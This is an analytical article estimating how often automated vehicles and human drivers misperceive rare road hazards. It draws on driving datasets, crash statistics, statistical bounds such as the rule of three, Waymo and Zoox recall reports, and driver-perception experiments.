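In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present a Waymo dataset of 4,021 challenging 20-second driving segments and report that such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving, measured in miles. They used automatic rules to select 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, from 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. Human reviewers accepted 30% of that material, which leaves roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. This figure covers all the situations together, so each kind is rarer.

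The number of encounters this share represents depends on how long each one lasted. If each lasted 20 seconds, at speeds of 25 to 60 mph, the vehicles had one every 400 to 1,000 miles.

Many of these encounters involved only familiar objects and scenes. The dataset's 11 categories include difficult intersections, cyclists and cars cutting in. The category closest to unfamiliar objects, "foreign object debris", is one of the three largest. It covers animals, furniture, flooded roads and roadside fires. If it made up a fifth of the encounters (an invented figure, for illustration), a vehicle would have one such encounter every 2,000 to 5,000 miles.

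The true rate could be higher because the selection rules depend on labels from automatic detection and tracking software. An object that the software missed may not have triggered any rule, and the human reviewers checked only what the rules had selected. Waymo also used the vision-language model Gemini to search for some rare objects, which may have found some of those the software missed.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept a much larger share: 20,000 clips from just over 100,000 candidates recorded by Motional, a company that develops automated vehicles. That is almost 20%, about 600 times Waymo's share, but it doesn't measure how often cars meet unfamiliar scenes, because engineers had filtered the recordings before the selection. Huang and colleagues also warn that their difficulty levels don't reflect how often such scenes occur in ordinary driving.

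Their selection also counted an unusual object only if it changed the vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it brake. Gemini scored each candidate clip from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored at least 5. This process can therefore miss misperceptions. If a vehicle fails to detect a ladder beside its path and drives on as usual, the clip gets a low score and is excluded.

### Counts in driving images

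Embacher and colleagues had annotators inspect all 423,798 images from 11 public driving datasets instead of relying on automatic selection. The annotators spent more than a minute on each image on average. In the 344,966 images of the training and validation sets, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 images, or 0.07%. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, an article from the software company Voxel51, Mostipak reports that these images have about 125,000 labels for traffic cones but only 14 for donkeys, in nine images.

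How often unusual objects appear in a dataset depends heavily on how its images were selected. Embacher and colleagues found that their rare classes were often about one-tenth as frequent as the classes in CODA, a collection of unusual road objects used to test camera detectors. However, their own source datasets aren't random samples of driving either. One consists of pictures taken in adverse conditions, and another shows objects that people deliberately placed on the road.

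Image counts also can't be converted directly into encounters per mile, because one object can appear in many successive images. Mostipak counted 493,322 car labels and 49 ambulance labels in nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second scenes labeled twice a second. The 49 labels could come from as few as two ambulances.

The dataset is also only 5.6 hours long, according to Huang and colleagues, or about 110 miles of driving at 20 mph. A hazard that occurs once every 10,000 miles would have about a 1% chance of appearing in it, so an object's absence from such a dataset is very weak evidence that vehicles seldom meet it.

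### Crashes with debris and animals

Crash records cover far more driving. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2023* (2025), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports 40,901 road deaths that year, or 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles, which implies about 3.25 trillion miles of driving.

*The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that the US had an average of 53,287 police-reported debris crashes a year from 2018 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 47,314 to 59,260. That is about 0.9% of the 6.14 million police-reported crashes in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*. The AAA Foundation, a US road safety charity, made the estimate by reading 901 police reports from Michigan and applying the results to national data.

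The AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 350,000 police-reported crashes with deer and other large animals in 2017. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimated in its *Wildlife-Vehicle Collision Reduction Study* (2008) that cars and large animals collide one to two million times a year. FHWA also cites an estimate of 365 million vertebrates killed on US roads each year, including birds and amphibians.

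The table divides the 2023 mileage by each count. The conversions are approximate because the counts come from different years.

| Event in the United States | Number per year | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash involving debris | 53,287 | 61 million |
| Police-reported crash involving a large animal | 350,000 | 9.3 million |
| Collision between a car and a large animal | 1 to 2 million | 1.6 to 3.2 million |
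| Vertebrate killed on a road | 365 million | 8,900 |

The figures for animal collisions differ by a factor of about 1,000, depending on which animals and collisions are included. They also include many familiar animals. *Fatality Facts 2023* (2025), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, cites a review of 147 fatal animal crashes in which 77% of the animals were deer. A model trained on American roads may have seen plenty of deer but fewer cattle, horses and bears, which were also among the animals in the review.

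How often cars meet animals also depends on where they drive. In *Investigation of Crashes with Animals*, an older study of five US states, animal collisions made up 21.0% of reported crashes on two-lane rural roads and 1.4% on urban roads. A fleet that operates only in cities would avoid most of this exposure to animals.

The number of debris crashes doesn't measure how often drivers misperceive objects either. About 23,000 of these crashes a year involved a falling or flying object, which the driver may have had no time to avoid. In another 5,800, the driver crashed after avoiding an object, so had evidently noticed it. These 5,800 crashes were 11% of the total but accounted for almost half of the deaths. The remaining 24,000 involved an object lying in the road, which the driver may have seen too late or not at all.

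The AAA Foundation's count leaves out live animals, work zones, objects outside the travel lanes, unreported crashes and every object that drivers passed safely. The crash rate is therefore a lower limit on exposure, which could be far higher. If one debris encounter in 1,000 led to a reported crash, a driver would have an encounter every 61,000 miles. At one in 10,000, it would be every 6,100 miles. Both ratios are hypothetical, since crash reports don't record the encounters that ended safely.

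### Many hazards, each very rare

Two vehicles can have the same exposure rate but very different prospects for improvement. Suppose one vehicle can't handle ten hazards that each occur once per 100,000 miles, and another can't handle 10,000 hazards that each occur once per 100 million miles. Both meet a hazard they can't handle about once every 10,000 miles.

Now suppose that engineers permanently fix each hazard after its first appearance. If there are N hazards and each occurs r times per mile, the expected rate of unfixed hazards after n miles is

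$$R(n) = N r\, e^{-rn}$$

The last factor is the probability that a given hazard hasn't appeared yet. After one million miles, the first vehicle has almost certainly met all ten of its hazards, and engineers have fixed them. The second has met only about 100 of its 10,000, so its rate has fallen by 1%. Halving that rate takes 69 million miles, and cutting it by 99% takes about 460 million.

Road hazards have a heavy tail when very rare ones together make up a large part of the total. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that driving more miles and fixing whatever goes wrong then improves safety quickly at first and very slowly later.

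Liu and Feng, who describe the "curse of rarity" in training, argue instead that the main problem is how rare dangerous events are, and that the shape of the distribution isn't essential. They are right about a single hazard, since the expected wait for its first appearance depends only on its own rate. But the shape does matter for predicting how fast the total will fall, as the two vehicles show.

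The assumption that each fix covers only one hazard is more doubtful. If training on a mattress also taught the system to avoid sofas and rolled-up carpets, one fix would cover a group of hazards. With 100 groups of 100 hazards each, the second vehicle would meet each group about once per million miles, and its rate of meeting hazards not yet fixed would fall by 63% in the first million miles instead of 1%.

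Alcorn and colleagues found that training on unusual poses helped little with objects left out of the training, but a lidar obstacle map can detect a mattress and a sofa without separate training for either.

An operator can estimate how often its fleet will meet new hazards by keeping a record of every hazard, including those it has fixed. The Good–Turing estimate of this rate is the number of hazards that have appeared exactly once, divided by the miles driven. After a million miles, the first vehicle would probably have no such hazards on record. The second would have about 99, which correctly implies that it will meet a new hazard about every 10,000 miles. The method only works for hazards that somebody notices, so missed objects that had no consequences wouldn't be recorded.

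### How many miles prove that an error is rare?

A vehicle that drives a million miles without a certain error could still make it occasionally. If errors occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

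If a fleet drives n miles without making a given error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For a million miles, the bound is three errors per million miles, or one per 333,000. To show with 95% confidence that the error occurs less than once per 10 million miles, the fleet needs to drive 30 million miles without making it. If the fleet makes the error once, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and it needs about 47 million miles.

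A vehicle would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than the 2023 US average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. Liu and Feng consider it impractical to test a vehicle's safety in ordinary traffic because doing so would take hundreds of millions of miles, citing Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016).

Driverless fleets have since reached that scale. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. If a particular kind of error had never occurred in those miles, the upper bound on its rate would be one per 42 million miles. At that rate, vehicles driving the 3.25 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year would make the error about 77,000 times.

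The bound also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, but software updates can introduce new errors. If only the latest tenth of the 127 million miles came from the current version, the bound would be one per 4.2 million miles. The bound applies only to the roads and weather in which the fleet drove, so miles in Phoenix are weak evidence about snow or cattle on country roads.

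Measuring how often a vehicle makes an error when it meets a rare object takes even more driving. By the same rule, showing that a vehicle misses fewer than 1% of mattresses in its lane requires 300 encounters without a miss. If it meets one every million miles (an invented rate), that means 300 million miles. Engineers could stage 300 encounters much faster on a test track, but doing so for each of 10,000 kinds of hazard would take three million trials, and they would still have to identify the hazards in advance.

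## How often have automated cars misread the road?

US regulators don't publish a count of the objects and scenes that automated cars have misread. The closest substitute is a series of short recall reports in which companies tell NHTSA what their software did wrong. Companies usually respond to the defect by sending new software to their cars or restricting where they drive, without a workshop visit. They write the reports using logs that outsiders can't inspect, but the reports are still the best public evidence of whether the software failed to perceive something, or perceived it and then made a bad decision.

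### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the software detected water the car might not be able to cross. The car slowed but kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time.

The software detected the flood, and its error looks mainly like a bad decision. But the report doesn't give the software's estimate of the water's depth. If the software classified half a metre of water as a puddle, it misperceived the flood. If it estimated the depth correctly, or had no estimate and continued anyway, the fault lay in planning.

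As a first remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. This lowers the exposure rate but leaves the conditional error rate unchanged, because the software still judges water the same way. Exposure also didn't fall to zero. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

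### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway construction produced far more documented errors. Waymo lists 13 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so these six are the clearest perception errors in the 2026 recalls.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the second case, a car may have detected every cone correctly but driven between two of them to avoid a merging truck, for example. Waymo doesn't state how many cars made each error.

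The recall covered the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The new software addressed both causes by improving the recognition of construction zones, ranking them higher among the hazards to avoid, and slowing the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also began identifying planned closures in advance, so the cars would depend less on reading a sign in time. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

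The errors occurred again in the autumn, when Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. The last three entries came three days after a change meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures (Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). The new recall describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition was at least part of the problem (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

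Mostipak's counts show that traffic cones are common in driving data, but their arrangement differs from one closure to the next. The scene, rather than the cones, may therefore have been unfamiliar, though only Waymo can check this against its training data.

In another incident, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre to slow all the traffic, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that video of this circulated widely. The software may not have identified the police cars, or it may have identified them and treated them as slow traffic. The car's path in the video fits both explanations.

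California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The DMV noted that the November incidents followed corrective action for those in May. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

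Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that an automated car can identify everything on the roadway but often can't understand context. His description fits the traffic break, but it fits the Phoenix cases less well, because Waymo says the cars there did not recognise the signs.

### Smoke and a hidden police officer

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 after one of them drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas. Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that heavy smoke hid the scene and that firefighters had not yet closed it off with cones. The empty vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote operator guided it out in reverse.

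Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. This perception error had two parts: the smoke hid whatever was behind it, as it would have for a human driver, and the software didn't respond in time to the smoke itself, which was a reason to stop. Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before the recall, the top US auto safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

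A second Waymo recall in November, also covering 4,488 vehicles, concerns an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong reports that the car stopped at the officer's signal, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that had been out of sight. Waymo found that the software didn't reliably keep following an instruction while the person who gave it was hidden.

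The software had read the officer correctly, so a test on single pictures would have recorded a success. It failed seconds later, when it lost information it already had. Uber's software also lost information before the Tempe crash, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label.

### Earlier recalls

In several older cases, the software also detected an object but misjudged it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 Waymo vehicles with software from before 20 December 2023. Earlier that month, two Waymo cars had hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement. A truck that points one way and travels another is a good example of covariate shift, and the second collision shows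 that cars running the same software can repeat an error.

In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo said its perception software had given the pole a low damage score, which estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. This counts as a perception error because the perception software produced the score, but the software could have made the same error even if it had located the pole exactly.

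NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. The recall followed an investigation NHTSA opened in May 2024. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, that investigation began with 22 reports, 17 of them collisions. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to return few laser pulses, so a missed detection is plausible. The recall report doesn't confirm this, because its field for the cause contains only the letters "NR". The same field is empty in the 2026 reports on flooding, construction zones and smoke.

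In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox describes a risk that a vehicle could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right next to it. Zoox considers this very unlikely while the vehicle is moving. A person pressed against the side of the vehicle is probably a rare view for its sensors, even though people are familiar objects.

### School buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that came out of a side street and did not stay stopped for such a bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes another Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September that year, then drove on before the arm had folded back.

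A car that slows to 5 mph for a bus has evidently detected it. The software may have misread the stop arm, or it may have read the arm correctly and judged that it could go. In a statement quoted in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's safety chief said the resulting recall was about slowing and stopping appropriately, which fits either cause.

The December 2025 recall covered about 3,000 vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because Waymo cars had continued to pass stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations occurred after the date Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A stopped school bus is hardly an unusual scene on American roads by the definitions used here, although Waymo's co-chief executive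 Tekedra Mawakana had called one of the 2025 incidents an "edge case".

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance feature, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

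If the system failed in these crashes, it probably failed at perception, since glare and fog degrade the camera images it relies on. But opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect. Four crashes are also weak evidence of how often the system misreads a foggy road, because the count leaves out every misreading that a driver corrected.

### What crash and disengagement reports add

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports cover far more events than the recalls but give much less information about causes. One describes a collision in Austin in May 2026 that closely resembles the case of the hidden officer. According to the report, police were directing traffic, and the Waymo car stopped, then drove into the junction at 8 mph after the cross traffic had cleared. Waymo blacked out the street names and the exact date.

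The explanation in the later recall differs from what a reader might conclude from those movements alone, namely that the software had never recognised the officer. People who sort crash reports by cause have to make this kind of guess repeatedly, so a share of crashes "due to perception" calculated from such reports is only as accurate as those guesses.

California's disengagement reports, which companies filed for their test vehicles, include events that didn't end in a crash. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control because of a failure, or when the test driver takes over for safety. Companies briefly described each cause, and researchers have grouped these descriptions into categories such as perception, planning and hardware.

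The results depend heavily on when test drivers take over and how companies word their reports. A cautious driver takes over early, sometimes when the car would have managed. One company may write "perception" where another writes "unwanted manoeuvre" for the same event. The reports also left out driverless taxis carrying the public, which have no test driver.

Perception's share of disengagements is also easy to misread as a rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's test cars have 40 disengagements due to perception and 60 due to other causes in 100,000 miles. If engineers then halve the other causes, perception's share rises from 40% to 57%, although the cars misperceive things as often as before.

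### From incidents to a rate

A recall covers every vehicle with the faulty software, so the number of vehicles recalled is almost unrelated to the number of errors, as the 2026 recalls show.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events described |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | 1 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 |
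| Waymo, officers directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 |

The four Waymo figures add up to 16,638 vehicles, but they mostly count the same cars several times.

The companies name poor recognition as at least part of the cause in 18 of these 27 events. These are the six in Phoenix, the 11 in the autumn and the one with smoke. Poor recognition may also have contributed to the seven events of 18 May, so the share that involves it is between 67% and 93%. This range is weak evidence about driving in general, because the events are a small group that led to recalls and 24 of the 27 concern closed freeway lanes.

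Calculating a rate per mile requires the number of miles driven under the same conditions. The 11 autumn entries into closed lanes happened in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days across the fleet, but the public accounts don't include how far the cars drove on freeways in that time. To use two invented figures, 100,000 freeway miles a day would mean one entry every 364,000 miles, and 20,000 a day would mean one every 73,000. Waymo's published total of 127 million driverless miles can't supply the missing mileage because it runs only to September 2025. The company began driverless rides on California's freeways two months later, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

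Counts of misread scenes could also rise because a fleet grows, even if the rate per mile falls. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The conditional error rate is even harder to obtain, because it requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. Eleven entries in 1,000 encounters would be a rate of 1.1%, and 11 in 50,000 would be 0.02%. Waymo could calculate this from its logs.

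The entries also came in groups. Five cars made the error on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. If the eight entries reported up to 6 November include the three from 5 November, then 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days. Such grouping is expected when every Waymo car runs the same software, because the cars tend to respond to a row of cones in the same way, whereas human drivers have different habits.

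The rule of three, which turns error-free miles into an upper limit on the error rate, assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster, a million error-free miles on the same few roads are weaker evidence than the formula implies. A confusing road closure may cause no errors for months and then seven in one night. With ten times as many automated cars, it might cause 70 before anyone intervened.

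### Errors that leave no record

Most misperceptions probably never appear in any of these records, because they have no effect or only make the car brake a little late. Remote staff can also step in before a mistake becomes an incident. Waymo's remedy for construction zones included more remote assistance for cars that had already entered one.

An event without a collision becomes public only if someone notices it and has a reason to disclose it. Waymo found the bus incident of 22 September through its own monitoring. A media report prompted the school-bus investigation, and a bystander's video publicised the traffic break. Zoox had to notify NHTSA of the smoke incident under a federal exemption programme for automated vehicles. None of the 11 autumn freeway entries caused a collision, so a study based only on crash reports would have missed them all.

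The five recalls of 2026 also include no false detections, such as braking for a shadow. These errors may go unrecorded unless another vehicle hits the car from behind. The public record therefore gives a minimum number of errors, weighted towards those that put a car somewhere it shouldn't have been.

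## How often do human drivers fail to perceive what is on the road?

Human drivers leave fewer records of their errors than automated cars do, because nothing logs what a person saw. Researchers have to question drivers after a crash, film them, or test them in a simulator.

### What crash investigators found

The most widely quoted US figures come from NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). From July 2005 to December 2007, investigators monitored emergency radio and tried to reach crashes before the police cleared them. They interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the vehicles and the road. The published estimates use 5,471 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationwide.

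For each crash, the investigators identified a critical event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car turning across another's path. They then normally chose a single critical reason for that event, often the last failure in the chain leading up to it. They assigned this reason to a driver in about 94% of crashes, and 40.6% of those driver reasons were what NHTSA calls recognition errors.

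A later summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), puts the figure at 41%, with a margin of about two percentage points. That is 845,000 of the 2,046,000 crashes with a driver-related reason, or 39% of all 2,189,000 crashes.

| Type of recognition error | Share of crashes with a driver-related reason (%) |
|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance | 20.3 |
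| Distraction inside the vehicle | 10.7 |
| Distraction outside the vehicle | 3.8 |
| Inattention, such as daydreaming | 3.2 |
| Other or unknown | 2.5 |

"Inadequate surveillance" means that a driver failed to look, or looked but did not see. The survey doesn't separate the two, and it has no category for drivers who saw an object but mistook it for something else. It also counts some failures of perception under other categories. In one case, a woman turned left at night across the path of a car she couldn't see because of headlight glare. The investigators coded this as misjudging a gap or speed, which is a decision error.

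NHTSA states in both publications that a critical reason is neither a cause nor a finding of fault. In another case, a pickup driver lost control while passing a minivan in heavy rain, on rear tyres with less than a millimetre of tread. The investigators recorded the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, and driving too fast for the conditions as the critical reason. Better tyres might have prevented the crash. People often overlook this distinction, as in a letter filed with a copy of the 2015 summary at Maine's legislature, which cites NHTSA as showing that drivers cause 94% of accidents and uses this to argue against vehicle inspections.

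The survey has little to offer on unfamiliar objects, because an object or animal was the critical event in only 1.4% of the crashes.

### What cameras add

Naturalistic driving studies use cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars to record their everyday trips. The largest US study, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,500 people. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, by Dingus, Guo and colleagues, analysed 905 of the study's crashes that caused injury or damage. Distraction was a factor in 68.3% of them and doubled the risk of a crash, according to a summary of the paper on the risk website Likelier. By comparison, driving well above the speed limit raised the risk about 13-fold, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016).

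If distraction doubles the risk of a crash, about half of the 68.3% of crashes that involved a distracted driver would have happened anyway, so distraction accounts for about 34% of all the crashes. The doubled risk and the 68.3% also imply that people are distracted for about half of their ordinary driving. If p is the share of driving with a distraction, distracted driving's share of crashes is 2p/(1 + p), which equals 68.3% when p is 52%. These calculations assume that distraction alone causes the doubled risk.

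Seacrist, Maheshwari and colleagues, in *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, applied the crash survey's list of critical reasons to 369 filmed SHRP 2 crashes in which the filmed driver was at fault. Recognition errors made up 56%, compared with 41% in the survey. Nearly all of the difference comes from distraction inside the car, which made up about 24% in the filmed crashes and 11% in the survey. Inadequate surveillance was almost the same, at 19% in the filmed crashes and 20% in the survey.

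One likely reason is that a camera records a driver reaching for a phone, while an investigator at the roadside may depend on the driver to admit it. The samples also differ. Seacrist and colleagues studied only certain age groups, with an emphasis on young and old drivers, and in more than half of the crashes in their sample, the car left the road. Even with film, coding a crash involves judgement. Two coders working separately chose the same critical factor in 73% of the crashes, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

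Looking away is the simplest way to miss something. At 100 km/h, a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds travels 56 metres without seeing the road. Cameras can often record this, but not always. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* excluded 204 of the same 905 crashes from its analysis of eye closure because the video didn't show the driver's eyes for long enough or the driver wasn't in the seat throughout. Even clear video shows only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at something without noticing it.

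### Looked but failed to see

Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle often say they looked but did not see it. Researchers call the resulting collisions "looked but failed to see" crashes. In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) studied them in three experiments with a real car inside a projection dome. Drivers approached a crossroads while one vehicle came from each side at 30 mph, starting 25, 60 or 95 metres away. At that speed, a vehicle covers 25 metres in under two seconds.

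In the first experiment, the screen sometimes went white as the driver reached the junction, and the driver had to say which vehicles were coming and point to where they had been. The 30 drivers failed to report 20 vehicles, 14 of which were motorcycles. Each driver had met three motorcycles, so the drivers missed about 16% of them. Cars were four times as common as motorcycles, but the drivers missed only four of them.

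Across all three experiments, drivers failed to report between 13% and 18% of the motorcycles. They had often looked directly at the motorcycle they failed to report, and some pulled out in front of it. How long they had looked at it did not affect whether they reported it, but they were more likely to fail to report it if they had made several head movements since or if more time had passed. Robbins and colleagues therefore suggest that some drivers see the motorcycle and then forget it while checking the other direction. Waymo's software made a comparable error when it stopped following a police officer's signal after traffic hid the officer.

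Forgetting would need a different remedy, since making motorcycles brighter helps only if drivers fail to see them. The evidence for forgetting is indirect, because a driver who looks at something without taking it in gives the same answer as one who takes it in and then forgets it. Most drivers in the first experiment were in their early twenties, so the rate may differ for more experienced drivers.

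Expectation probably matters as well. In *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018) added a motorcycle or a taxi to photographs of driving situations. People missed the motorcycle twice as often as the taxi. They noticed motorcycles more when the task gave them a reason to, so the motorcycles were not simply too hard to see.

### Unexpected people and animals

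People who concentrate on one task can miss something obvious that they aren't expecting, an effect called inattentional blindness. *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults* (Saryazdi, Bak and Campos, 2019) tested this in a simulator with 64 drivers, half aged 20 to 35 and half 65 or older. On each short trip, the driver had to judge whether the car would fit between two rows of parked vehicles, and then drive through or around them. A bus shelter 14 metres before the parked vehicles sometimes had a person standing in it and sometimes a poster of the same person. After four of the trips, the drivers had to pick what they had seen from four images.

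In the first of these tests, 38% of the drivers who had passed a person chose wrongly, as did 82% of those who had passed a poster. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so there is no sign that the drivers who passed the poster had noticed it. Some drivers who missed the person guessed correctly, so the 38% understates how many missed the person. If all of those who missed the person guessed at random, they made up about half of the group.

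On a final trip without parked vehicles, all 64 drivers noticed the person or poster. This suggests that judging the parking gap had taken up their attention earlier, but by the final trip they had also taken four tests and knew what to look for. The fourth test is a fairer comparison, and 22% of drivers still missed a real person in it while judging the gap.

Drivers also notice less when their main task is harder. *Perceptual Load Induces Inattentional Blindness in Drivers* reports that in a similar simulator test with 42 drivers, participants were less aware of an unexpected pedestrian or animal when the gap was hard to judge. *The Elephant in the Road* reports a similar effect from listening, with demanding traffic updates on the radio markedly reducing drivers' awareness of an unexpected animal.

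These experiments may overstate the danger, because the person in the bus shelter never seemed about to step into the road. Drivers notice more urgent hazards more often. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment that showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked them to judge whether each scene was safe. About 10% failed to report a child running towards the road, while more than half missed an adult or child standing near it. Memory tests can also miss unconscious reactions, and Saryazdi and colleagues think a driver might respond to an object without being able to report it afterwards. They measured what drivers recognised, not how quickly they braked, which matters because a car at 80 km/h travels 22 metres during each second of delay.

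Only a handful of studies have tested inattentional blindness outside the laboratory, according to *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*.

### Darkness and fatigue

At night, a driver can look toward a dark object on a dark road and still not see it, because it has almost no visible outline. The crash survey is a poor guide to how often this happens, partly because its investigators didn't cover crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. They also named glare as the critical reason in only 0.4% of crashes, but they could assign a crash to a driver's decision even when glare had hidden the other car, as in the left-turn case.

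A driver who is asleep perceives nothing, and sleep accounted for 3.2% of the driver-related critical reasons in the crash survey. Fatigue short of sleep is harder to identify. Drowsy driving accounts for 1% to 2% of crashes in official US statistics, but Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018) note in their AAA Foundation brief that many studies suggest the problem is much larger. In the crash survey, 23.2% of fatigued drivers made at least one performance error, such as oversteering, compared with 10.8% of drivers who weren't fatigued. These are errors in controlling the vehicle, so they don't show how much fatigue impairs perception.

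### Do attentive drivers mistake what they see?

Almost all of this evidence concerns things that drivers failed to notice or remember. Several findings suggest that drivers who pay attention may rarely mistake what an object is. People in the laboratory named almost every rotated object when they had about two seconds to look. In the simulator, all 64 drivers noticed the person or poster when they had no gap to judge. In the crash survey, the "other or unknown" group is just 2.5%, and it is the only recognition category where a misidentified object would obviously belong.

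None of this evidence tests the claim directly, because the laboratory pictures showed isolated objects and the bus shelter held an ordinary person. Even with a perfect score from 64 drivers, the true error rate could be almost 5%, by the rule of three. An investigator would also struggle to learn that a driver had mistaken a concrete block for a cardboard box unless the driver said so. The claim is plausible for large objects in good light, but less so for small, dark or distant ones.

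Even attentive drivers misjudge where things are and how fast they are moving. Such errors were the critical reason for 3.2% of the survey's driver-related crashes. Robbins and colleagues cite evidence that people think smaller objects are farther away and will take longer to arrive, which may lead drivers to pull out too close to a motorcycle they have correctly identified.

### A rough rate per million miles

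The US had 6.14 million police-reported crashes in 2023, over about 3.25 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.89 crashes per million miles. Recognition errors were the critical reason in 37.8% of all the crashes in the 2008 report, which gives

$$1.89 \times 0.378 \approx 0.71 \text{ crashes per million miles}$$

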